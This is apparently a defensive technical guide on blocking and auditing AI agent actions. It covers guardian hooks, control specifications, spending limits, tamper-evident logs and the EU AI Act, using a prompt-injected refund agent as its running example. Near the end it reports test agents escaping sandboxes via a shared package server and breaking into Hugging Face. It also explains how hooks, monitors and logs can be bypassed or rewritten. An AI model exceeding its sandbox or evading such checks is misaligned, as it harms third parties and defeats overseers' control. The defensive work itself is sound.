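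The shop has to limit what such a rule can shut down, because anyone can email white text to a refund address. If one suspicious email pauses the whole agent, an attacker can keep closing the refund desk by sending one email each morning. The software could instead freeze refunds for the customer concerned and pause the agent only when several customers appear in the same incident. Each automatic pause should also alert a person, who may need to undo it.

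Some harms happen too quickly for an alert to help. If an agent emails the customer list to an outsider in a call that takes 300 milliseconds, the harm is done when the call succeeds, so only a check that runs before the call can prevent it.

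## Blocking an action before it runs

Once an outsider has read the customer list, the shop can't undo the disclosure. It may recover a refund, but only if the customer or the bank cooperates. Restoring the agent to an earlier state doesn't help with either. According to the documentation of Grida, a design-software project, rewinding an agent's conversation is "a prompt rewind, not a world rewind". The files, commands and network requests from the deleted steps remain.

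The data needed to check an action before it runs is usually already available. Just before a refund, the agent's software has the tool's name, the order and the amount because it is about to write them to a span. It can also send them to a checking program and wait for the result before issuing the refund. That program can apply the "refund outside the complaint" condition unchanged.

Some conditions need changes before they can block an action. A condition that checks for more than 2 refunds when a run ends, for example, has to count refunds during the run and block the third. A monitor on daily refund totals can't become a check on any one refund, because each refund looks normal when it happens.

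### The Agent Control Standard

The Agent Control Standard is an open specification for checks of this kind. Zenity's chief technology officer, Michael Bargury, co-created it, and it became public on May 27, 2026. On September 2, OWASP announced that the standard had been donated to its generative AI project. According to its launch release, no single company owns or controls the specification, although the two coordinators named in the release both work for Zenity.

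The standard's main mechanism is the hook, a function that the agent's software runs at a fixed point before an action takes effect. The hook sends details of the action to a guardian agent, a separate program that decides whether the action may go ahead. Despite its name, a guardian agent can consist entirely of fixed rules. The launch release lists three decisions: allow, deny and modify. *Standardizing the Control Plane for AI Agents* (Fogel, 2026) adds ask and defer. Fogel's employer, Pillar Security, is a founding contributor to the standard and sells runtime controls.

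Hooks cover the whole session, including its start and end, user messages, tool calls, document searches, memory reads and writes, and the creation of sub-agents. A deployment can implement a small mandatory core and add the rest later.

For traces, the standard extends OpenTelemetry and OCSF, so a guardian's decision can reach both the trace store and the SIEM. It also covers an agent bill of materials, which is an inventory of the agent's models, tools, MCP servers, memory stores and knowledge sources. The inventory has to be live, because an agent can pick up a new tool while it runs, and a list compiled for the release would miss it.

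In an example from OWASP's *Agent Observability Standard*, which has the same three-part design, a user asks an agent to analyse a PDF, the agent finds a PDF tool, and the inventory adds the tool and notifies the security team. In another, software checks the new component against policy and disables it if nobody has approved it. But both responses come after the component has been added, so the agent could use the tool before the check finishes. The shop should also have the tool-call hook refuse any tool that isn't on the approved list.

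### One refund through the guardian

In the white-text run, the agent asks to refund the coffee machine although the visible complaint mentions only the kettle. The messages below adapt the field names in OWASP's samples:

```
REQUEST TO THE GUARDIAN
hook          toolCallRequest
tool          issue_refund
parameters    order: coffee machine; amount: £260
session       the run's id

REPLY
action        DENY
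reason        "The complaint does not mention this order."
```

The request doesn't contain the complaint, so the guardian uses the session id to look up the goal that the shop recorded at the start of the run. That goal mentions only the kettle, so the guardian refuses the call. The agent's software returns the reason to the model and never contacts the payment server. The toaster refund fails in the same way, while the kettle refund goes through. If the software still records a span for each refused call, the trace has twelve spans instead of fourteen, because the payment server produces none for the two refusals.

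The guardian could also modify a request. If the agent entered the £35 kettle refund as £350, the guardian could correct it. OWASP's sample replaces a database query for every customer record with one for the ids and names of 100 customers. But the model has to be informed of the change. Otherwise it may tell the customer to expect £350, or report that the company has only 100 customers. The trace should keep both versions of the request.

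In OWASP's samples, the decisions available to the guardian depend on the hook. The guardian can deny or modify a memory write, so it could keep the note "this customer need not return goods" out of memory. It can deny a document search but not modify it, so if one paragraph of the returns policy contained an injected instruction, the guardian would have to block the whole search or let the paragraph through.

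### What the project has built

The standard launched as version 0.1.0, a public preview. A July 2026 copy of the *Agent Control Standard* project's README lists the documentation, definitions and requirements under that version and the working parts under "What's next". Under this plan, version 1 will add instrumentation for agents, a sample guardian and the software that translates events for OpenTelemetry and OCSF. Version 2 will produce the bill of materials in existing inventory formats. Version 3 will add support for deny and modify decisions in MCP and in A2A, a protocol for messages between agents, along with a sample agent that obeys those decisions.

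The launch release refers to open-source "reference implementations", but *The Hard(er) Challenge in Agent Governance Is Authorization* (Montenegro, 2026) reported in June that the reference implementation was still planned. It also found that major agent frameworks, including LangGraph, AutoGen and the Claude Agent SDK, had not yet added native support. A team that wanted to follow the standard in mid-2026 would have had to write much of the connecting code itself. OWASP's page for the *Agent Observability Standard* is also labeled a work in progress, so its code samples are better evidence of the design than of finished software.

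### Microsoft's Agent Control Specification

Microsoft released its own Agent Control Specification, also abbreviated ACS, on June 2, 2026, six days after the other standard launched. The specification is part of Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit. It was previously called Agent Shield, according to Geordie AI's *Geordie Extends Microsoft Partnership to Support Agent Control Specification*.

The operator writes a manifest, a file that specifies which policy applies at which point. At each point, the host (the software that runs the agent) submits a snapshot of the situation, and the policy engine returns a verdict. In Microsoft's example, an email agent may write only to colleagues, so the policy checks the address before each message is sent and refuses any outside recipient. The same manifest works in Python and Node, so a security team doesn't have to rewrite the rule for each application.

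| | Agent Control Standard | Microsoft's Agent Control Specification |
|---|---|---|
| Main design | Messages between an agent and a separate guardian | A policy engine that the host calls |
| Checks | Session events, messages, tool calls, searches, memory, sub-agents | Start-up, input, before and after model and tool calls, output, shutdown |
| Decisions | Allow, deny, modify; Fogel adds ask and defer | Allow, warn, deny, escalate, transform |
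| Inventory | Live bill of materials | List of tools in the manifest |
| Telemetry | Extends OpenTelemetry and OCSF | Structured records with content removed by default |
| Status in mid-2026 | Preview of the specification | Public preview with working software |

Microsoft's list has no separate check for memory writes, so to check them the operator would have to expose memory as a tool. The list does include a check on tool results before the model reads them, so the host can remove an instruction hidden in a parcel-tracking reply.

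Microsoft's *Agent Control Specification* describes the engine as stateless and deterministic. A stateless engine keeps no data between checks, so if the host leaves earlier refunds out of the snapshot, the engine can't detect that a £175 refund is the second one on a £350 order. A deterministic engine produces the same verdict from the same inputs. But a policy can use a score from a classifier or a model judge as an input, and a model judge may score the same email differently the next time.

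The host can also submit labels for the data an agent has handled. Microsoft's reason is that a credential can be safe at one moment and risky later. An agent may use a token for the chat service Slack to post a meeting summary, but the same token becomes dangerous once the agent has read a confidential document. An ordinary permission check would allow the agent to post in both cases, because it checks only whether the token permits posting. At the shop, a policy could block an email to one customer after the agent has opened another customer's order.

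Montenegro, an analyst whose favourable comment appears in the Agent Control Standard's launch release, is nonetheless sceptical about the standard's prospects. He considers the two projects incompatible in their details and sees them as early evidence that agent controls will fragment. He argues that shared protocols such as MCP don't threaten any platform's business, but that the power to decide what agents may do keeps customers on a platform. He acknowledges that regulation could force platforms to cooperate.

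### Simpler preventive controls

The shop doesn't need either specification to stop a bad refund. Older safeguards can do much of the work.

An **allowlist** permits only the tools, programs or destinations listed on it. Some allowlists can also limit which operations an agent may perform. For example, Nvidia's OpenShell, software that runs agents in sandboxes, can let an agent read from a service but not write to it, according to Biometric Update's *Nvidia adds identity and delegated authority controls for AI agents*. An allowlist of tools would not stop the white-text refunds, since the agent needs `issue_refund` for its normal work. An allowlist of recipients could stop the agent from emailing the customer list to a stranger.

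**Scoped credentials** limit what a login or access token can do. Zuplo's *What Regulators Now Expect From AI Agents* quotes the joint government guidance, which recommends limiting access to "the exact resources, operations and timeframes needed". The shop could issue a ten-minute token that only allows refunds on the kettle order. The payment server would then refuse the other two refunds even if the agent's software had no hooks. But something other than the agent has to choose which order the token covers, or the hidden text could influence the choice.

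**Spending limits** cap how much an agent can spend or how many calls it can make. With a daily limit of £300 per customer, the agent in the white-text run could refund the kettle and the toaster (£83 together) but not the coffee machine. The limiter has to reserve each amount before payment. Otherwise, two £175 refunds arriving at the same moment could both be approved because each is checked against the full £300. CleverThis' *Guards* (2026) describes checks on budgets, call counts and forbidden tools that can block a call even when the agent's general settings permit it.

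An **approval gate** suspends an action until a person approves or rejects it. agentgateway (2026) gives the example of an agent that tries to replace a credential outside the usual maintenance window, when it's unclear from the context whether this is legitimate. The approval should cover the exact action and expire soon afterwards. If it covers only "a refund", the agent could get a manager's approval for £350 and then submit £900. The gate's records also include the approval rates and review times the shop needs to judge how carefully its managers review requests.

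A **circuit breaker** stops an agent after repeated failures, such as three failed refund calls in five minutes. After a pause, it may allow one test call and let normal work resume if that succeeds. Suppose the payment server pays the £35 refund for the kettle but its reply gets lost, so the agent assumes the refund failed and tries again. If the replies keep getting lost, a breaker that stops the agent after the third failure limits the shop to three payments, or £105 in total. Giving the refund a unique id, so that the server recognises a repeat, would limit the shop to the one payment it owed. The breaker doesn't stop the white-text attack, because all three refunds succeed.

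| Control | Telemetry it needs | Telemetry it produces |
|---|---|---|
| Allowlist | Tool, program or destination | Refused items; changes to the list |
| Scoped credential | Agent, customer and task | Each token's issue, use, refusal and expiry |
| Spending limit | Amount; running total across runs | Reserved and spent amounts; refusals |
| Approval gate | Exact action; evidence for the reviewer | Reviewer, decision, time and text shown |
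| Circuit breaker | Outcomes of recent calls | Reason it opened; who or what reset it |

The running totals and failure counts have to be stored outside the agent's process, or restarting the agent would reset them. For credentials, Biometric Update describes an IBM design that records the person as the subject and the agent as the actor. The shop could use such a record to supply the field that OpenTelemetry's April conventions lack.

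Many organisations don't have these controls. Zuplo cites a Kiteworks survey in which 63% of organisations couldn't limit agents to an approved purpose and 60% couldn't quickly shut down a misbehaving one. Both companies sell related products, and Zuplo advises readers to weigh the figures with that in mind.

### Delay and wrongful refusals

Rule-based checks add very little delay. Help Net Security's *OWASP Agent Memory Guard* (2026) reports a median of 59 microseconds for the guard, which screens memory reads and writes. PointGuard AI claims less than 0.1 milliseconds for its checks on actions and about 0.1 seconds for inspection by small language models. At 0.1 seconds per tool call, the five calls in the white-text run would take half a second longer in total, which a customer waiting for an email wouldn't notice. Human approval can take minutes, or all night if the request arrives after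 closing time.

Wrongful refusals are a more serious drawback. In a test of 40 attacks and 15 harmless cases, the memory guard raised no false alarms, but with so few harmless cases, its false positive rate could still be as high as 18%. The guard also missed three attacks. Two were access tokens slightly too long to match its patterns, and the third was a 58,913-byte entry just below its size limit.

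A guardian can refuse fewer honest requests if it has more context. agentgateway gives the example of deleting database records, which looks dangerous but is wrong to refuse if the user has asked the agent to "clean up my test data". But attackers can supply context too. The white text claims that head office has ordered the refunds, and a guardian that accepts this as the user's intention will permit them. Context should therefore turn a refusal into a permission only if it comes from a source that the attacker can't write to.

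The harm from a wrongful refusal also depends on what happens next. The shop's "refund without a return" check wrongly flags 5% of honest refunds. At 80 refunds a day, that is about four, which a member of staff could review in a few minutes each. Holding those refunds does little harm compared with losing £260. The same 5% would be too high for a coding agent that makes thousands of file edits a day. An operator can measure the rate of wrongful flags before refusing anything by using Microsoft's "warn" verdict, which lets the action proceed and records the warning.

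Simply blocking an action can also lead an agent to try riskier routes, according to Airlock Digital, which sells software that controls what may run on company computers. Its product therefore gives the agent the reason for the block or an approved alternative, according to Help Net Security's *Airlock Digital blocks unauthorized AI agent actions at the endpoint* (2026). The announcement gives no figures for how often this works. This feedback should help an agent that has made a mistake, but a hijacked agent could use a message such as "refunds above £300 need approval" to choose smaller amounts. The shop can give the model a general reason and record the exact rule only in the trace.

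### Guardian failures and missed hooks

The guardian can crash, time out or lose access to the data it needs. If the agent's software then permits the action, an attacker has a reason to cause the failure. Microsoft's engine fails closed, meaning it returns "deny" after an internal error. This protects the money but can halt legitimate work. For example, one malformed email that crashes the guardian could stop all refunds. Running each check in a separate process would limit the crash to that sender's refund.

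A guardian can also work normally and make the wrong decision. Nvidia tested an AI reviewer in ten half-hour sessions and two two-hour sessions, in which other agents tried to gain write access to a protected code repository. The reviewer made 416 decisions and wrongly approved one malformed proposal that included write access. OpenShell's fixed check rejected the resulting policy before it took effect, and no agent wrote to the repository. Even a low error rate matters because an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 1-in-416 chance of approval, an attacker would have an even chance of at least one approval after about 288 attempts. The experiment therefore supports using a model's judgement alongside hard limits rather than in place of them.

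Neither safeguard helps if an action never reaches it. The actions missing from an agent's traces can bypass these safeguards too: calls to functions that a developer forgot to instrument, connections that scripts open on their own, and requests from thieves who use the agent's token directly. Agent Governance Toolkit's *Agent Control Specification (ACS)* explains that in Microsoft's design, the engine only issues a verdict and the host enforces it. A compromised host can ignore the verdict or submit a false snapshot.

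Security companies offer controls that enforce the rules further from the agent. Help Net Security's *ThreatLocker adds external controls for AI agent access and execution* (2026) describes controls that sit outside the AI software and still apply when an agent launches other programs. Nvidia's Sentry, a reference design, runs on separate hardware, where it monitors agents and can isolate them. These controls are harder for an agent to switch off, but they may lack context about the task, such as the fact that a customer complained only about a kettle.

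The shop could combine the two by making the payment server require proof of the guardian's decision. The guardian would sign a permit for one refund of £35 on one order, and the server would accept it once. A script or thief with only the agent's token then couldn't get a refund. The *Agent Governance Protocol* from BIAN, a banking standards body, has a similar sequence for paying an invoice. The agent's software states the intended outcome, obtains authority for one type of action and submits the action for evaluation, and a gate refuses anything that hasn't passed.

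### Monitoring for what the rules miss

Even a guardian that covers every action can apply only the rules it has. A series of small thefts may break none of those rules and go unnoticed until a monitor compares the runs. The shop can then add a rule that holds a customer's third refund in 90 days. HoneyHive, which is quoted in Microsoft's documentation, similarly argues that teams should keep using observability to find new failures and improve their controls, though it sells agent monitoring and so has an interest in that conclusion.

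Montenegro identifies a gap that better rules can't fully close, which is that a person often authorises a goal and leaves the agent to work out the actions. If a manager tells the refund agent to "keep customers happy after the recall", a hook can check whether the agent may issue £20 vouchers, but no record shows whether the manager meant to allow them. Montenegro considers this a problem mainly for open-ended agents, since an operator can list a narrow agent's actions in advance. In the voucher example, someone has to read the trace afterwards and decide whether the agent stayed within what the manager intended.

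The shop needs to check the guardian with the same ledger comparisons and planted tests it uses to check its alerts. If the payment ledger shows a refund without a matching permission, that refund must have bypassed the hook. A test refund that the guardian should refuse will show whether an update has disconnected the guardian from the payment tool.

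## Using traces as evidence of compliance

The shop can show the results of its ledger comparisons and planted tests to an auditor, customer or regulator. It would usually summarise them in a control mapping, where one row might read "ASI02: covered". "Covered" could mean that a safeguard exists, that it operated throughout a period, or that it works against the risk, and the shop needs different evidence for each claim.

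### Existence, operation and effect

To show that a safeguard exists, the shop can produce the rule, its version number and the record of the release that put it into use, but this evidence describes one moment. Prediction Guard's *EU AI Act compliance audit log*, a vendor's article, points out that a policy document doesn't prove enforcement. Installed code can also fail to enforce a rule. Microsoft's *OWASP Agentic Security Initiative (ASI 2026)*, a self-assessment of its Agent Governance Toolkit, traces two incidents to placeholder functions that were meant to verify trust but returned "true" for every request.

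To show that the safeguard operated, the shop needs records from the whole period. It also needs a count of the events the safeguard should have checked, taken from a separate source such as the payment ledger. Microsoft's *Known Limitations & Design Boundaries* describes a developer who connects the toolkit to an agent but forgets to load the policy files. The dashboard shows "governed" while the software allows every action, so a screenshot of it would look like evidence that the safeguard operated.

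A safeguard can run on every refund for a year and still miss every attack, so the shop also needs tests with known attacks and known honest cases. The shop should report the result as a rate with a margin of error, along with a description of the attacks tested.

Ordinary security audits mostly deal with the first two claims. Many software companies give their customers a SOC 2 report, in which an accounting firm examines the company's controls. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on a given date, and a Type 2 report also covers whether they operated over a period of months. Auditors call this "operating effectiveness", but it doesn't establish the third claim, because a control can pass by running as the company described it. The auditor doesn't normally attack the agent to find out whether the description was good enough.

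### An evidence row for ASI02

Suppose the shop turns its "refund without a return" monitor into a check that holds suspicious refunds for staff to review. The row below covers July to September 2026. The figures are invented, and the refund counts exclude planted tests.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Risk | ASI02, Tool Misuse and Exploitation (OWASP agentic list, 2026 edition) |
| Unwanted event | The agent refunds an order of £50 or more without the return that the policy requires |
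| Safeguard | The payment server holds the refund until a member of staff reviews it |
| Versions | Rule 3.2 and its hash; agent 1.4; the responding model's name; returns policy of 1 June |
| Evidence that it exists | Rule text; release record of 20 June; name of the person who approved it |
| Evidence that it operated | 7,364 requests checked: 6,983 passed, 359 held and then released, 22 held and then refused |
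| Independent count | 7,360 refunds paid, according to the payment ledger |
| Gap | 18 payments without a check on 14 August, after an update disconnected it for five hours; staff later found one of them improper |
| Evidence that it works | On 1,000 refunds that staff had already investigated, it held 16 of 20 fraudulent ones and 49 of 980 honest ones |
| Planted tests | One bad refund each night; held on all 92 nights |
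| Known misses | Orders under £50; false reports of lost parcels; fraud that satisfies the returns policy |
| Records | Ledger export, check log and traces, with a hash of each file |
| Owner and next review | Payments manager; 1 October, or sooner if any listed version changes |

The gap is visible only because the row contains two independent counts. The check passed or released 7,342 refunds (6,983 + 359), but the ledger shows 7,360 payments, so 18 refunds went out unchecked. The nightly tests missed this because the check failed and recovered during the day. An auditor who drew a random sample of 25 payments would have had only about a 6% chance of picking any of the 18. Software can compare all 7,360 payments with the check log with little extra work, so the shop has no reason to rely on a sample here.

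The row supports only a narrow claim about one kind of bad refund, and its figures on effect are weaker than they look. The test contained only 20 fraudulent refunds, so catching 16 is compatible with a true recall anywhere from about 58% to 92%. The 22 refusals show that the check stopped some bad refunds, but nobody knows how many it let through. In the white-text attack, the check would hold the £260 refund for the coffee machine but pay the £48 refund for the toaster.

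According to AAIF's *The EU AI Act and the new rules for building AI agents*, a useful record shows what the agent requested, what happened, and which model and policy version were in force. A safeguard's log may leave out what happened. Microsoft acknowledges that its toolkit's audit log records what an agent attempted and whether the software allowed it, but doesn't verify the result. If a refund is approved and the payment then fails, such a log still shows the refund as allowed, and the ledger is needed to show the outcome.

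### Microsoft's two mappings

When Microsoft launched the toolkit in April, it advertised evidence collection "covering all 10 risk categories" on the OWASP list (Microsoft, 2026). The toolkit's documentation gives two different accounts of that coverage. The compliance mapping, last updated in March 2026, marks all ten categories "covered". The self-assessment, in a copy from June 1, lists eight risks as fully covered and three as partially covered.

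Those figures add up to eleven because Microsoft includes an "ASI11", Agent Untraceability, which isn't among OWASP's ten. Comparing the headline figures requires removing that category, which leaves seven full and three partial.

| Category | March mapping | Self-assessment |
|---|---|---|
| ASI01 Goal hijack | Covered: a policy engine refuses forbidden actions | Full: pattern matching on incoming messages |
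| ASI03 Identity | Covered: a cryptographic identity for each agent | Full: removal of personal data; role-based permissions |
| ASI04 Supply chain | Covered: a bill of materials for AI components | Partial: a fixed list of tools; no bill of materials |
| ASI06 Memory | Covered: access rules for memory; claims checked across several models | Partial: tamper detection; no memory sandbox |
| ASI09 Human trust | Covered: approval workflows | Partial: an audit log; no approval workflow |
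| ASI11 Untraceability | Not listed | Full: a tamper-evident log |

The self-assessment counts a message filter as coverage of goal hijack. The filter compares each incoming message with a list of blocked patterns, so the white-text notice would pass unless someone had written a pattern for it. Microsoft states on its limitations page that the toolkit doesn't detect indirect prompt injection that corrupts an agent's reasoning, or connect individually permitted actions that add up to an attack, such as reading a customer list and then posting it to a public channel. The customer-list example is a clear case of tool misuse (ASI02), yet the self-assessment also marks that risk "full".

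The ratings make more sense as claims that code exists. Microsoft's *NIST AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)*, another assessment of the toolkit, defines "fully addressed" as production-ready code with tests and documentation. The OWASP self-assessment doesn't define "full", but it lists similar evidence, mostly paths to source files. Both files listed for identity abuse concern removing personal data, which can limit what leaks but wouldn't stop the refund agent from using a manager's login.

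Some of the disagreements may come from different ideas of what counts as built. The March mapping cites a specification document as evidence for its bill of materials, so a design could exist even though, according to the self-assessment, the toolkit doesn't generate the bill itself. The approval workflow is harder to explain. The March mapping names a source file for it in an extension, while the self-assessment says the toolkit has no such workflow built in. A buyer who needs approvals would have to install a specific release and test whether a high-risk action waits for a person's approval.

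Microsoft discloses much of this itself. The self-assessment opens with a disclaimer that it is "NOT a validated certification or third-party audit" and tells organisations to do their own assessments with qualified auditors. The limitations page adds that the toolkit is not a turnkey compliance solution. A salesperson or a busy compliance officer could easily copy the ratings into another document without the disclaimers.

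The self-assessment is numbered 1.0 but doesn't identify the toolkit release it describes, and Microsoft does not appear to have published a later edition of either mapping. Microsoft's *Changelog* page contained only a placeholder in early June. Rubinlake's *Agent Governance Toolkit*, a consultancy's review from September, mentions version 4.1.0 and reports that version 4.0.0 merged 45 Python packages into five. Some of the file paths that the self-assessment cites as evidence may therefore be out of date. Rubinlake also found no cited production deployments and mentions an independent test that resulted in 15 published ways around the toolkit's controls.

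### Tamper-evident logs

An auditor who accepts a log as evidence also needs some assurance that nobody has edited it. Microsoft's toolkit uses a hash chain, in which each entry's hash depends on the entry before it:

```
h_i = H(h_(i-1) || e_i)
```

Here *e_i* is the text of entry number *i*, *h_i* is its hash, and the two bars mean that the software joins the previous hash and the new entry end to end. *H* is the hash function. Microsoft uses SHA-256, whose output is always 64 hexadecimal digits, and nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same output. The chain starts from an agreed value, *h_0*:

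```
h_1 = H(h_0 || "refund kettle £35")
h_2 = H(h_1 || "refund toaster £48")
h_3 = H(h_2 || "refund coffee machine £260")
h_4 = H(h_3 || "email customer")
```

Suppose an intruder changes £260 to £26 in the third entry. To check the log, an auditor starts from *h_0* and recomputes each hash in turn. The first two match but the third doesn't, so the auditor knows the log first goes wrong at the third entry. Deleting the toaster entry also breaks the chain, because the software computed *h_3* from *h_2*. So does inserting an entry or swapping two.

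But the formula is public, so anyone with write access, including the intruder, can change the third entry, recompute *h_3* and *h_4*, and leave a log that passes every check. An ordinary computer can do this for a million entries in seconds. Deleting entries from the end is even easier, since the shorter chain is already valid.

An outside anchor closes this gap. The shop regularly sends its latest hash to an outside party, such as a time-stamping service or the auditor, which stores it with a date. If the log later produces a different hash at that position, someone has changed an entry at or before it. The anchor has to be outside the company's control, because a company facing a fine has as much reason to rewrite its log as an intruder does.

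Entries written since the last anchor can still be rewritten. If the shop anchors every hour on the hour, an attacker who obtains a refund at 14:02:07 has almost 58 minutes to change the record. The shop could anchor after every large refund instead.

| What happens | Chain alone | Chain with an outside anchor |
|---|---|---|
| Someone edits an old entry and leaves the later hashes alone | Detected | Detected |
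| Someone edits an entry and recomputes the later hashes | Missed | Detected if an anchor covers the entry |
| Someone deletes the latest entries | Missed | Detected if an anchor covers them |
| The agent's software writes a false entry | Missed | Missed |
| The software never logs the event | Missed | Missed |

The last row matters most for agents. If nobody instrumented the refund function, the hash chain goes from "look up order" to "email customer" with every hash correct. Numbering events before they enter the log would reveal entries lost on the way, because event 41 would follow event 39. But a refund that never reached the logging code never gets a number, so only comparing the log with the payment ledger would reveal it. Microsoft rates the toolkit's coverage of untraceability as full because the toolkit has a hash chain and a code scanner that flags missing audit logging. The self-assessment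 does not mention an outside anchor or a comparison with outside records.

Hash chains also conflict with deletion. If an entry contains a customer's email and the customer asks the shop to delete it, removing the text breaks the chain. The shop can avoid this by putting only a hash of the email in the entry and storing the text elsewhere. It should add a long random number to the text before hashing it, because an outsider could otherwise guess a short message such as "refund please" and confirm the guess by hashing it. Deleting both the text and the random number then removes the content without breaking the chain. When old entries expire, the shop can keep the hash of the last deleted entry as the starting point for the rest.

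### Logging duties under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, unlike OWASP's list, creates legal duties, including several about logs that apply to "high-risk" systems. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* describes the two main groups of these systems. Annex III of the Act lists stand-alone systems in fields such as biometrics, employment, education, migration and access to essential services. Annex I covers systems built into products that EU safety law already regulates.

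The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the duties for both groups. It entered into force on July 27, 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*. The high-risk requirements now apply from December 2, 2027 for Annex III systems and from August 2, 2028 for Annex I systems. A company that claims in October 2026 that its traces satisfy Article 12 is describing preparation for a future duty. Microsoft's March mapping still gives August 2026 as the Act's date.

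The AI Act divides the duties between providers and deployers. In the amended text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a provider develops a system, or has one developed, and supplies it or puts it into service under its own name. A deployer uses a system under its own authority. "Putting into service" includes supplying a system for the company's own use, so a company that builds and runs an agent can be both its provider and its deployer.

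| Article | Who has the duty | Duty |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Provider, through the system's design | The system can record events automatically throughout its lifetime |
| 19 | Provider | Keep the logs under its control for at least six months |
| 26(6) | Deployer | Keep the logs under its control for at least six months |
| 72 | Provider | Collect and analyse data on how the system performs after release |
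| 73 | Provider | Report serious incidents to the authorities |

The shop's refund agent probably isn't high-risk, since Annex III doesn't list refunds. If the shop added an agent to assess customers' creditworthiness before letting them pay in instalments, that agent would probably fall under the annex. Being outside the EU wouldn't exempt a British shop, because the Act also applies when people use a system's output in the EU.

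According to the European Commission's *Article 12* page, the article requires the logs to help identify situations in which the system may present a risk or has changed substantially, and to support both the provider's monitoring after release and the deployer's monitoring of the system's operation. The traceability must be "appropriate to the intended purpose of the system". The article specifies minimum contents only for remote biometric identification systems. Logs for those systems must include the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match, and the people who verified the result.

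For other systems, the Act gives no specific guidance on which data to record, as appliedAI Institute's *Record-keeping* notes. Two providers of credit agents could therefore log very different things. OpenTelemetry's default spans would record that the agent called a scoring tool, but leave out the applicant's income and the score. A provider would struggle to argue that such a trace helps anyone identify a risky situation. The Act doesn't mention spans or prompts, though, so a provider could also meet the requirement with a well-designed log that isn't a trace.

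Articles 19 and 26(6) set the retention period for logs, which Article 12 does not specify. Logs must be kept for a period appropriate to the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other EU or national law provides otherwise. The shop's 14-day retention period would be far too short for a high-risk agent. Personal data law still applies, so the six-month minimum doesn't permit a company to keep every customer's email indefinitely. The requirement covers only logs under the company's control. The vendor of a rented agent may hold most of the traces, so the deployer should settle access to them in the contract.

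Microsoft's *Record Retention Policy for AI Governance Artifacts* maps such a rule incorrectly. It requires audit logs to be kept for three years and cites Article 12(2) of the AI Act as part of the legal basis, although that paragraph doesn't mention retention. It also labels Colorado's AI law with the number of an earlier Colorado law on insurers. A company that followed the schedule would keep logs for longer than the EU minimum, but it might keep personal data for years because it wrongly believed Article 12 required it. An auditor who looked up the citation would also have reason to doubt the rest of the table.

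Article 72 requires the provider to collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime, so someone has to review the logs as well as store them. Article 73 requires the provider to report a serious incident to the authorities once it has established a link between the system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one. The report is generally due within 15 days after the provider learns of the incident, but the limit is 10 days for a death and two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure.

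The Act defines a serious incident as one that leads to death or serious harm to health, disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. A wrongful refund of £308 would be very unlikely to qualify. A credit agent that rejected applicants because of their ethnicity might, and the provider would need to know quickly which decisions were affected. With a trace that includes the inputs and the model version, it could find out in hours. Until the provider has informed the authorities, it must also avoid altering the system in ways that could affect a later evaluation of the causes, so an engineer who immediately rewrites the agent's instructions could put the provider in breach.

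MintMCP's *AI agent governance act deadline*, a vendor's guide, gives the maximum fine for breaking the high-risk rules as €15 million or 3% of global revenue.

### Private audit standards

A customer may still demand an audit from a company that isn't subject to these duties. AIUC-1 is a private standard written for AI agents. Its publisher, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, also insures agents, so it has a financial interest in both the standard's adoption and its accuracy. The 2025 text requires companies to log an AI system's processes, actions and outputs to help them investigate incidents and explain the system's behaviour (requirement E015).

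AIUC-1 offers other evidence for ASI02 besides logging. Requirement D003 calls for restrictions on unsafe tool calls, and D004 calls for outside experts to test tool calls. The publisher also provides crosswalks, tables that match its requirements to other frameworks, including OWASP's. A crosswalk would help the shop find the requirements relevant to tool misuse, but a match shows only that two documents cover the same subject. The shop's customers would learn more from the D004 test report, especially if it described the attacks and how many succeeded.

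ISO/IEC 42001 (2023) is an international standard for managing AI across an organisation. Under its control on event logs, A.6.2.8, the organisation decides at which stages of a system's life to enable logging, which must at least include when the system is in use. The organisation also largely decides what the logs contain. A certificate covers the organisation's management system, and the organisation can exclude controls if it justifies doing so in a statement of applicability. A customer who wants to know whether the refund agent's tool calls are logged should therefore ask for that statement and a sample log along with the certificate.

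The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, published its AI Controls Matrix in 2025. It contains 243 control objectives in 18 domains. The logging and monitoring domain includes protecting logs from changes, restricting access to them, synchronising clocks and responding to anomalies. If the payment server's clock runs two minutes behind the agent's, a refund can appear to happen before the request that caused it. A company can complete the matrix's questionnaire itself, so a customer should check whether an independent assessor reviewed the answers.

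### Why mappings need version numbers

In OWASP's 2025 list for applications built on language models, excessive agency was LLM06 and supply-chain risk was LLM03. In the edition published in August 2026, excessive agency is LLM03 (Meiri of Akamai, 2026, *The OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 2026*).

Suppose the shop's mapping from July 2026 reads "LLM03: covered", with its inventory of approved plug-ins as evidence. A customer who looks up LLM03 in September will conclude that the shop has limited the agent's permissions. The row looks complete and every link works, so nobody has a reason to question it. Including the list's year, as in "LLM03:2025", would prevent the mistake.

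The same applies to everything else the row depends on. The EU's high-risk dates changed in July, and Microsoft merged most of its toolkit's packages between releases. A row can also go out of date when no outside document has changed, for example when the shop switches to a new model and the test results still describe the old one. If the shop stores each version in its own field, software can find every row that an update affects.

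Updating the code number may not be enough, because a category's definition can change too. Meiri reports that the 2026 edition expanded "System Prompt Leakage" into "Hidden Context Exposure", which also covers descriptions of tools, user roles and permission models. The shop's evidence for the old category might be a test showing that the agent won't reveal its standing instructions. Under the new definition, the shop also has to test whether a customer can get the agent to explain that refunds under £50 don't require a return.

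## What telemetry showed in the agent incidents of 2026

Real incidents leave messier evidence than the shop example does. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Both companies have since published what their systems recorded and when someone noticed.

The agents were attempting ExploitGym, a collection of cybersecurity tasks, in sandboxes meant to isolate them from the internet and from each other. According to OpenAI's technical report, they used a shared package server called Artifactory to leave each other messages and reach the internet. They compromised part of Hugging Face's production systems between July 11 and July 13. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on July 16 without knowing who was running the agents, and OpenAI traced the intrusion to its own agents on July 20.

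### Warnings before the attack

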